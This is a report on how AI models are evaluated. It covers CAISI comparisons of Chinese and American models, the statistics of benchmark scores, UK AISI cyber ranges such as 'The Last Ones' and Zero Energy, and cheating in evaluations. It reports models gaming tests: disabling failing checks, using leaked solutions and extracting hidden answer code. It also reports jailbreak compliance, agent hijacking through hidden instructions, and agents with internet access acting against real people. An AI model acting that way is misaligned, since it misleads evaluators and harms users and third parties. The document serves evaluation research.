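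NIST is trying to make such choices more uniform. In January 2026 it asked for comments on a draft guide, AI 800-2, which covers defining objectives, selecting benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot serve every purpose, and recommends them particularly to evaluators who are short of time, expertise or resources.

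### DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking

The centre published its first comparison on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Of the four, only gpt-oss has public weights. The centre used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that it had built with universities and other agencies. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. It solved "over 20% more" software engineering and cyber tasks than V3.1.

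Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* put the American advantage at 20 to 80%. Both versions fit the scores in CAISI's next report. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4 scored 66.7% and V3.1 scored 54.8%, so Opus 4 led by 12 percentage points and solved 22% more tasks. On Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, GPT-5 scored 73.5% and V3.1 scored 40%, so GPT-5 led by 34 points and solved 84% more tasks. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, the American and DeepSeek scores were close, at 90.2% and 89.0%.

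The differences in security were larger. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get round a model's refusals, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The centre also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent handles for its user. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow the hidden instructions than agents built on the American frontier models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details in a simulated environment.

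A ratio like 12 can correspond to very different levels of danger, such as a rise from 1% to 12% or from 5% to 60%. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gave one pair of underlying rates. The older R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for American models.

The centre also reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" narratives of the Chinese Communist Party as the American models did. It built this test itself because no standard one existed. It also found that one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. iHLS identified that model as GPT-5-mini.

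Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and the centre published its evaluation on 12 December. It compared the model with GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss and the three DeepSeek models on eight benchmarks. The centre called it the most capable Chinese model at its release but "only a modest improvement" on V3.1, particularly in cyber tasks and mathematics. The two models tied on Cybench at 40%. On CVE-Bench, where the model attacks software with known vulnerabilities, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5% and V3.1 scored 36.7%. This gap looks more than modest, but it may represent only about two tasks, because the centre's version of CVE-Bench had 15 tasks in the logs it described that autumn. In mathematics, Kimi K2 Thinking narrowly beat GPT-5 on one test, 93.1% to 91.8%.

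To test political content, the centre asked the same kinds of question in four languages and measured the average share of party talking points that the answers agreed with. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic, so testing only in English would have missed most of the agreement. The centre had added questions since September, so these percentages cannot be compared with the earlier DeepSeek results. It published no hijacking or cost results for the model.

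### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month lag

The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, covers capability and cost but not security or political content. CAISI (2026) ran the model on its own servers with the highest reasoning setting and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond as a check. The nine benchmarks gave these results, in per cent except for the last row:

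| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | no result | 46 |
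| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| Combined score (points) | All five domains | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

The centre derived the combined score and the lag with a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams:

1. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), which is 50% when ability and difficulty are equal and rises as ability exceeds difficulty.
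2. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of successes and failures. The centre used 35 models and 16 benchmarks, including older ones. It gave equal weight to the five domains and to each benchmark within a domain.
3. The centre converts ability into points so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 is 460 points above V4, so its odds are about 14 times better (10^(460/400)). On a task where V4 has an even chance, GPT-5.5 has a 93% chance.
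4. The centre then plots ability against release date. V4 performs about as well as GPT-5, which came out about eight months before it. On the same chart, the American frontier as a whole tends to lead the Chinese one by about eight months.

V4's score has a margin of error of 28 points either way. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the top American score rose by about 33 points a month between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so the margin is less than a month's gain at that rate.

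The choice of benchmarks matters much more. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests, came within a point of it on GPQA-Diamond and was 5 points behind on SWE-bench Verified. It was 14 to 17 points behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, which account for most of the lag. V4's score on CTF-Archive-Diamond is partly an estimate, because the centre inferred it from results on some of the challenges. The mathematics tests hardly help to rank the models, since every model scored at least 90%.

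DeepSeek chose different benchmarks for its own report, and on those V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. V4 was therefore about two months behind on DeepSeek's benchmarks, compared with eight months on the centre's. The centre's figure deserves more trust because two of its benchmarks, PortBench and the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, use non-public tasks that developers are less likely to have trained on. But a single figure does not show that V4 matched recent American models at mathematics and was well behind them at hacking.

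V4 did better on cost than its predecessor. The centre looked for an American model that was neither much weaker on public benchmarks nor much more expensive per token, and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% more. DeepSeek charges more than twice as much as OpenAI for new input ($1.74 versus $0.75 per million tokens), but less for output and only a fifth as much for input stored from an earlier step. A buyer choosing on price would therefore need to know what kind of work the model will do.

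### Why other estimates of the lag differ

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimated in May 2026 that open models were four months behind the frontier. In July, UK AISI put the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks alone. CAISI's next report also implied a lag shorter than eight months. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had about the same overall ability as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and about the same cyber ability as Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The lag was therefore six months overall and four months for cyber, so the choice of test subject alone can change the estimate by two months.

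The estimates also compare different groups of models. A figure for open models can include American ones such as gpt-oss, whereas the centre's figure covers Chinese models. The estimates also depend on whether the frontier includes models such as Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use in April 2026. The centre's chart for V4 included only public releases.

The estimated lag also depends on when it is measured. It grows by a month every month until a new Chinese model comes out, then shrinks suddenly, so an estimate from the day of a release will look better for China than one from the week before. The limit of one million weighted tokens may have made the American lead look shorter than a larger budget would have, because newer models gain more from extra computing.

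Estimates from the autumn vary just as much. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, Mozilla estimated in September that open-weight models were three to six months behind, and Epoch AI later found a gap of six to seven months between GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. The article suggested that tighter controls on chips and on copying American models' outputs could increase the lag to nine months.

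Bloomberg Intelligence seemed to find the opposite in October, when it concluded that the American lead had shrunk to a record low of 3%, according to the Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The figure comes from LiveBench, on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. The findings do not necessarily conflict, because a percentage gap on one benchmark does not correspond to a fixed number of months. A 2.3-point gap could take a few weeks to close if scores are rising quickly, or most of a year if they have nearly stopped rising.

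The estimated lag matters politically because some people want to use it to decide how much the United States can slow AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. On that view, revising the estimate from four months to eight would double the time available. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, found nobody in Washington with a clear answer to how large a lead would be enough. She argues that the answer depends less on benchmarks than on how threatening people think China's other advantages are. If she is right, a more exact estimate of the lag would not settle how much the United States can slow down.

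### The margin of error on a few hundred questions

GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of the 285 hacking challenges in CTF-Archive-Diamond. CAISI printed the result as 39.3 ± 2.9, and the standard formula for a percentage shows where the 2.9 comes from:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.393 × 0.607/285) = 0.029

The printed margin is one standard error. The usual 95% interval is about twice as wide, at 39.3 ± 5.7, or roughly 34% to 45%. Readers may confuse the two, especially because the later Kimi K3 assessment uses 95% intervals for its error bars.

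Opus 4.8 scored 48.4 ± 3.0 on the same challenges, 9.1 points more. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(2.9² + 3.0²), or 4.2 points, which gives a 95% interval from about 1 to 17 points. Opus 4.8 is therefore probably better at hacking, but the size of its lead is very uncertain. The centre could probably narrow the interval by comparing the models challenge by challenge, because many of the same challenges are likely to be hard for both.

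The right interval also depends on what the score is meant to describe. NIST's statistical report AI 800-3, summarised in NIST's *New Report*, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the benchmark's own questions (benchmark accuracy) from its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions (generalized accuracy). The interval of ± 5.7 suits generalized accuracy because it allows for the chance that another set of 285 challenges would have been easier or harder. It is too wide for benchmark accuracy, where the challenges are fixed and the only uncertainty comes from variation between the model's runs.

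Suppose that half of the variation in GLM-5.2's results comes from differences between challenges and half from inconsistency on the same challenge. The 95% margins, in percentage points, would then be:

| What the 39.3% describes | One run per challenge | Ten runs per challenge |
|---|---|---|
| These 285 challenges | ± 4.0 | ± 1.3 |
| Other challenges of the same kind | ± 5.7 | ± 4.2 |

Running a model repeatedly on the same challenges soon gives a precise estimate of its accuracy on them, but does much less to improve the estimate of its accuracy on other challenges. For that, the centre would need to test more challenges. NIST points out that two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Someone choosing a model for new work needs to compare generalized accuracy, but often sees only benchmark accuracy. NIST's statistical models can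 narrow the uncertainty intervals further, but they require more assumptions about the data.

They can also show differences that an average conceals. A group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether logical arguments are valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent when a question was repeated but varied more between questions, so a user could learn which table problems not to give them. For the logic problems, it would make more sense to ask each question several times and compare the answers.

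Even generalized accuracy covers only questions "of the same kind". All 285 hacking challenges come from one Arizona State University platform, so the interval applies to similar exercises, not to attacks on a company's network.

### Leaked answers, loopholes and faulty questions

No interval accounts for the possibility that a model saw the answers in training. This is a risk with any public benchmark because developers train models on much of the internet. The centre's defences include PortBench, whose tasks are private. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI disagreed, because GLM-5.2 scored well below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

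Such a result is only weak evidence that a developer trained on the public tests. V4 was 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on the public SWE-bench Verified but 16 points behind on the private PortBench, and GLM-5.2 had a similar pattern. But so did GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, which scored 73% and 41% on the two tests, almost the same as V4. PortBench may be better at separating the strongest models from the rest. The private score is still a safer guide to ability than the public one.

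A model can also find the answers during the test. In late 2025, NIST described how the centre had searched its old test logs with an AI tool and checked the successful cases of cheating by hand. On Cybench, it found that GPT-5 had used a published solution three times and o3, an earlier OpenAI model, once. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 looked up a newer version of the code in 2 of 498 tasks. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, passed 5 tasks without properly fixing the code, for example by disabling the failing check. On CVE-Bench, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a particular flaw to freeze a server, but instead flooded it with random data until it stopped responding.

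Successful cheating was rare on most of the centre's benchmarks, and o4-mini's five cases added only one percentage point to its score. Failed attempts were much more common. Every model in one comparison tried to guess at least one Cybench flag, and none succeeded. The centre cautioned that its tool may have missed some cases.

In February 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark it had developed, by examining 138 of the 500 problems that models often failed. At least 82 of the 138 (59.4%), or 16% of the whole benchmark, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, and it concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. The centre still used it in its reports on V4 and GLM-5.2, where it was one of two current software benchmarks. Faulty tests affect every model, so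 they distort the ranking less than the scores, but training on the problems can distort both.

On 24 July 2026, NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which keeps test questions secret to prevent leaks. NIST (2026) invites organisations to submit datasets that nobody else can see, each with a task to perform on it. Developers can volunteer their models, and NIST tests them in a closed environment and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. The programme began with three tests, on quantum dots, genomic data and events in videos, and had results from one model. NIST hopes to have hundreds of tests eventually. It warns readers in its *AITE FAQ* not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks while the collection is so small.

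Keeping test questions secret makes them harder to memorise, but it also makes their faults harder to find. Because SWE-bench Verified was public, its users were able to discover that a model could look up future repairs in the software's recorded history. AITE's questions are secret, so NIST and the organisations that supply the data will have to find such faults themselves.

### Whether the comparisons served a trade contest

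There are good reasons to suspect that the centre's comparisons were meant to promote American products. Trump's AI Action Plan directed the centre to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models and assess international competition in AI. When the DeepSeek results came out, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. The centre also chose which models to compare and what to measure.

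Some of these choices favoured the American side. The most natural American counterpart to V3.1 was gpt-oss, since both have public weights. In the table that CAISI published in December 2025, V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of eight benchmarks and lost only on the two cyber tests. DeepSeek "lagged" in the sense that it was behind the best closed models, which a company cannot run on its own machines. Matching the models by performance was reasonable, but the headline that DeepSeek's models cost more rested on a comparison with a single cheap American model.

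The political test checked only for the views of the Chinese Communist Party, so it can show that DeepSeek's answers lean towards Beijing but not whether American models lean towards Washington. The security comparison in the GLM-5.2 report was also uneven, because the centre tested American models with their developers' filters switched on but ran the Chinese models on its own servers without added filters. The comparison is useful to companies that host open weights without adding their own protections, but CAISI acknowledged that customers of Z.ai's own service might see different results.

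The disclosed methods answer part of the objection. CAISI said it committed to its benchmarks for V4 before seeing the results, which would rule out dropping those on which DeepSeek did well. It published settings and token budgets, and reported results that were awkward for the American side. V4 was usually cheaper than its American rival. None of 31 public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, and the model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests. However, it never refused to help with exploit development, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. All the successful cheating the centre found on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified was by American models, although Chinese models also made failed attempts.

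Committing to benchmarks in advance does not rule out a biased choice, because the centre already knew from its 2025 tests that American models had their largest lead in software and cyber tasks. Outsiders also cannot verify the commitment unless the centre publicly registers its benchmarks before testing. Nor can they rerun PortBench, which contributed a good deal to V4's lag. The American lead is well supported, since Epoch AI, UK AISI and Mozilla also found one, but the eight-month figure depends more on the centre's choices and is towards the long end of the estimates.

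The imbalance in what the centre publishes is harder to defend. It published reports on the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 after the reported halt to model assessments, but it appears to have published no comparable report on an American model since 2024. It uses American models in its tables as the standard for judging Chinese ones.

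## Tests of AI agents on cyber tasks and simulated attacks

The Commerce centre's last full reports on American models date from late 2024, when it and UK AISI jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. OpenAI's o1 solved 18 of 40 public hacking challenges (45%). The best of the comparison models, which included the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 14 (35%). The difference was only four challenges, and the exercises were far simpler than a whole attack.

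Models have improved a great deal since then. In 2025 the centre recorded 73.5% for GPT-5 on Cybench, which also has 40 public challenges, though the tests may have been set up differently. UK AISI sorts its own challenges into four levels, from "technical non-expert" to "expert". According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert challenge before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time. In December 2026 UK AISI reported that two OpenAI models had taken over a simulated company network that the institute had made hard to attack.

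### Separate challenges and simulated networks

Evaluators test a model's hacking ability in two main ways. One is to give the model self-contained problems, such as capture-the-flag challenges. A program can mark each attempt immediately, so testers can run many challenges, sort them by difficulty and see which skills the model lacks.

An attack on an organisation takes dozens of steps across many machines, and each step depends on what the attacker has already found. Evaluators test whether AI agents can carry out such attacks using a cyber range, a simulated network of machines, services and weaknesses that experts have usually arranged into a chain. UK AISI's ranges start after the attacker has gained access to the network.

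A chain of steps is much harder to complete than separate challenges because every step has to succeed. Suppose an agent has the same chance of passing each of 32 steps, and that failing any step ends the run. With a 90% chance per step, it completes the chain only 3% of the time (0.9^32). With 96% it completes the chain 27% of the time, and with 98% about half the time. Real steps differ in difficulty, but the calculation explains how a model can do well on separate challenges and still fail on a range, and how a modest improvement in the models can take a range from unsolved to regularly solved.

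Ranges are expensive to build, so evaluators have few. UK AISI had only two in May 2026, too few to show how much a model's success varies from one network to another. It therefore estimates the long-term trend from the separate challenges.

### "The Last Ones"

"The Last Ones", the simulated corporate network that Kimi K3 completed once in July 2026, has the longest published record of any range. The agent has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The designers grouped the steps into nine milestones, so an unfinished run still earns partial credit.

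The agent has standard security tools and a simple scaffold that lets the model alternate between reasoning and using a tool. A long run produces more text than the model can take in at once, so the software condenses the earlier history during the run, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, half of the attack. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, added results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and for a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview, meaning a version saved after further training. The completions so far are:

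| Model | Results published | Complete attacks | True success rates that fit the result (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | up to 26% |
| Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |

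The limits for 3 of 10 mark the range of true rates outside which that result would be very surprising. If the true rate were below 7%, three or more successes would occur less than 2.5% of the time. If it were above 65%, three or fewer would be just as rare.

The later version of Mythos Preview finished in six of its ten runs and the first version in three of ten, but ten runs of each are too few to establish a difference. If the two versions were equally good and chance alone distributed the nine successes among the 20 runs, a gap of three or more would appear 37% of the time. The later version would have needed nine completions for the difference to be statistically significant by the usual standard. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise in the completion rate from 30% to 60%, testers would need about 42 runs of each version, and each run might use 100 million tokens.

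In UK AISI's tests, the later version was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The improvement is therefore probably real, although its size is unclear. Because both versions had the same name, a result quoted for "Mythos Preview" is ambiguous unless the version is specified.

The first version of Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range. UK AISI therefore warned against concluding from this failure that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

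### What changes the score

The token budget has a large effect on results. On "The Last Ones", UK AISI gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens per run but gave two older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, at most 10 million, so their final scores are not directly comparable. Mythos Preview was still making progress at its limit, and UK AISI expected it to do better with more tokens, so its result of 3 of 10 applies only to that budget.

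An agent's tools also affect its results, and internet access is the most difficult tool to decide on. Real attackers can look things up, so UK AISI used to give agents internet access in some cyber tests. In August 2026 it disclosed that agents had used this access to act against real people, and it paused its highest-risk tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume, with tighter controls on internet access and live monitoring of runs. These controls protect outsiders, but they can lower an agent's score if it needs to look up the documentation for an unfamiliar program.

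Extra attempts are less useful to an attacker when someone is defending the network, because a failed attempt may alert the security team, which can then block the way in. In "The Last Ones", which has no defenders, a failed attempt only uses up tokens.

Defenders also make long attacks riskier, because each step can be detected. If each of 32 steps carried a 2% chance of detection, and detection ended the attack, an agent that made no technical mistakes would finish only about half the time. At 5% per step, it would finish 19% of the time. These detection rates are invented, and a careful attacker can choose quieter steps, but the example shows how much a range without defenders may overstate an agent's chances.

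### How fast the abilities are growing

UK AISI measures the trend with time horizons. It estimates how long each of its separate challenges would take a human expert, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes, with 2.5 million tokens per task.

In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, which would multiply it by about 2.8 in a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time, counting from late 2024, was 4.7 months, which would multiply the horizon by almost 6 in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then considerably exceeded both trends. UK AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

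Leaving out any one model moves the estimate of 4.7 months only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The figures for human time are less reliable, because UK AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. The tasks are also too short to show the limits of Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, since only six take eight hours or more and the longest takes 12. Without the token limit, the success rates would be too high to calculate a horizon.

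Some outside evidence supports the trend. UK AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the software tasks of METR, a research non-profit. Programming and hacking are related but distinct skills, so this supports rapid progress in general more than the exact figure for hacking.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned a parliamentary committee in late November 2026 that AI was approaching a "tipping point" at which systems could build themselves without human control. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* linked his warning to UK AISI's figures on cyber tasks. He may be right about the danger, but those figures measure performance on hacking exercises, not how close models are to doing AI research without people.

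### Zero Energy

By the spring of 2026 UK AISI needed a harder range. It built one, called Zero Energy, in five months with help from the American security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research domains, and protections such as a dedicated workstation for administrators and software that monitors for signs of attack. The agent's goal is to gain administrative control of the research domain.

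Zero Energy differs from "The Last Ones" mainly in that its designers built in no route to the goal, so agents have to find weaknesses nobody planted. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that both OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, succeeded in every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11. An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. The formula for a row of failures also works for a row of successes. With 95% confidence, 12 successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least 78% (0.05^(1/12)) under the same conditions. This is much stronger evidence of reliability than 3 or 6 successes in 10 runs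 on the easier range.

According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports a time of just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may refer to its fastest run.

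UK AISI also misconfigured the test, giving the models more access to internal systems at the start than it had intended, although they still had no login credentials. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether the models could have broken in from outside. UK AISI plans to correct the fault and test agents from one starting position outside the network and one inside.

A model solved the Zero Energy range the first time UK AISI used it, so the range was useful for measuring models only very briefly. It separates the two Astra models from GPT-5.6 Sol, but its completion rate does not show how large the difference is. A better model could score higher only by finishing faster or more cheaply.

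### How agents reach a score without the skill

A high score can also come from a fault in the test. The Commerce centre found cheating by agents in its old logs. In a 2025 write-up of these cases, NIST defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers built it, and distinguishes two kinds. In "solution contamination", the agent gets information that gives away the answer, such as a published walkthrough. In "grader gaming", it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the intended task.

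Successful cheating appeared in at least 0.3% of the logs on Cybench and at least 4.8% on the centre's version of CVE-Bench. On SWE-bench Verified, at least 0.1% of the logs showed successful cheating through contamination and at least 0.2% through gaming.

The definition does not depend on whether the agent broke a rule or knew that it was doing something wrong. NIST's *Background* explains that the evaluator's intention is what matters for a measurement. That is sensible, because the centre was partly at fault. Its instructions for Cybench had not forbidden agents to look up the answers. Its rules for CVE-Bench were too strict and could be read as banning agents from studying the target's source code, which human researchers do routinely. An agent that followed such a rule could score lower than an equally skilled agent that ignored it.

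The centre has since rewritten its rules and changed its set-up. NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* says that agents now take coding tests offline. In cyber tests they may install software and visit approved sites. Several AI models review the logs for cheating, comparing them with the intended solution, and people check what the models flag. Internet access can affect scores. When Scale AI, a company that also evaluates models, blocked a website that hosts many benchmarks, scores fell by about 15%.

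Taking a test offline does not stop an agent from gaming the scoring. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic gave models impossible versions of common tasks, so a model could succeed only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often.

Cheating can make a result almost useless, as happened when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR's test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. It calculates the length of task that a model completes half the time, so its horizon uses a 50% success rate instead of UK AISI's 80%. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one case it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with such attempts:

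| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

Suppose a model tries a long task ten times. It succeeds twice without cheating, fails three times without cheating, and cheats five times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 40% (two of five) if the testers discard the attempts that involved cheating. Even small differences in success rates on the longest tasks change the time horizon a lot, because those tasks determine where the curve falls to 50%.

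Each treatment has a flaw. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can make the model look too weak, because it might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had not been there. Counting it as a success credits the model with a skill it did not use. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks. The estimate of 270 hours is also an extrapolation, since it is far beyond the longest task in the test.

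METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the general trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. The conclusion is plausible, but METR's own test contributed little to it. Closing the loopholes and rerunning the long tasks would be better than choosing among the three treatments.

Cheating is especially hard to define in hacking tests, because finding a way in that the designers overlooked is part of the skill. The misconfiguration in Zero Energy is a borderline case. A real attacker would use the same kind of mistake, but it undermines any claim that the Astra models can get into such a network from outside. It does much less to weaken the claim that they can take over the research domain once they have a foothold.

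### From a completed range to a real network

A completed run of "The Last Ones" supports the claim that a model can attack small, weakly defended networks. Zero Energy extends this claim to a small network with much better protections but no human defenders. Both claims assume that someone directs the model, gives it access to the network and, if the model is closed, gets round its safeguards.

Real networks differ from Zero Energy in ways that make them harder to attack. Many have a security team that responds to alarms, but the range had neither people nor an AI system to do this. UK AISI had also turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and the range's software lacked the latest security updates.

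Other differences probably make real networks easier to attack, such as employees who make mistakes and old systems that nobody has replaced. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The range left out cloud services, which most organisations use and which could make real networks either easier or harder to attack.

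UK AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". This is true of the models' abilities, since a better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance could improve their performance. But the results are not a minimum for the models' success against real companies, because an alert security team could push the success rate well below what UK AISI saw.

Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. He based this judgement on the range test and on the NCSC's knowledge of how badly many networks are protected. He said the test does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

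The best available evidence on evasion comes from Irregular, a private evaluator. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in 100% of Irregular's separate network-attack challenges, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On challenges that required evading defences, GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, hardly better than the 51% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, which had failed Zero Energy. Irregular judged that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. If these results hold more widely, a range with active defenders would show a smaller advance than Zero Energy did.

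There is still little evidence from real systems. In a two-week exercise, UK AISI staff used several frontier models to look for faults in a staging copy of their own research platform. They found several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The exercise shows that models can find serious weaknesses in a real, defended system when staff work with them and nobody tries to stop them. ITPro reported that the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Attackers may be using AI more, or victims may be noticing it more, but the count doesn't show how much of the work the AI did.

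In April, UK AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Zero Energy only partly met that aim. The gap will matter more once comparable models have public weights, because their developers will no longer be able to enforce safeguards. Haigh expected the weights of such models to become public during 2027, assuming open models stay four to six months behind the frontier.

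UK AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker. A skilled person could take over where an agent gets stuck, and a novice might get much further with an agent than without one. To measure that difference, evaluators need to test people as well as models.

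## Studies with human participants: biology, chemistry and persuasion

In October 2026 Scale AI and the Commerce centre released DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that has both legitimate and harmful uses. It is the first benchmark from a research agreement they announced in February 2025, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The government chose the subject. Experts compiled the questions, evaluators with PhD-level training reviewed them, and Scale keeps them private.

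Scale tried the questions on about 30 frontier models. The models generally answered about half of them correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. The models' danger ratings for the questions often differed from the experts' ratings. Even when a model recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose, it usually answered. Scale's researchers found no increase in refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, though they had expected one.

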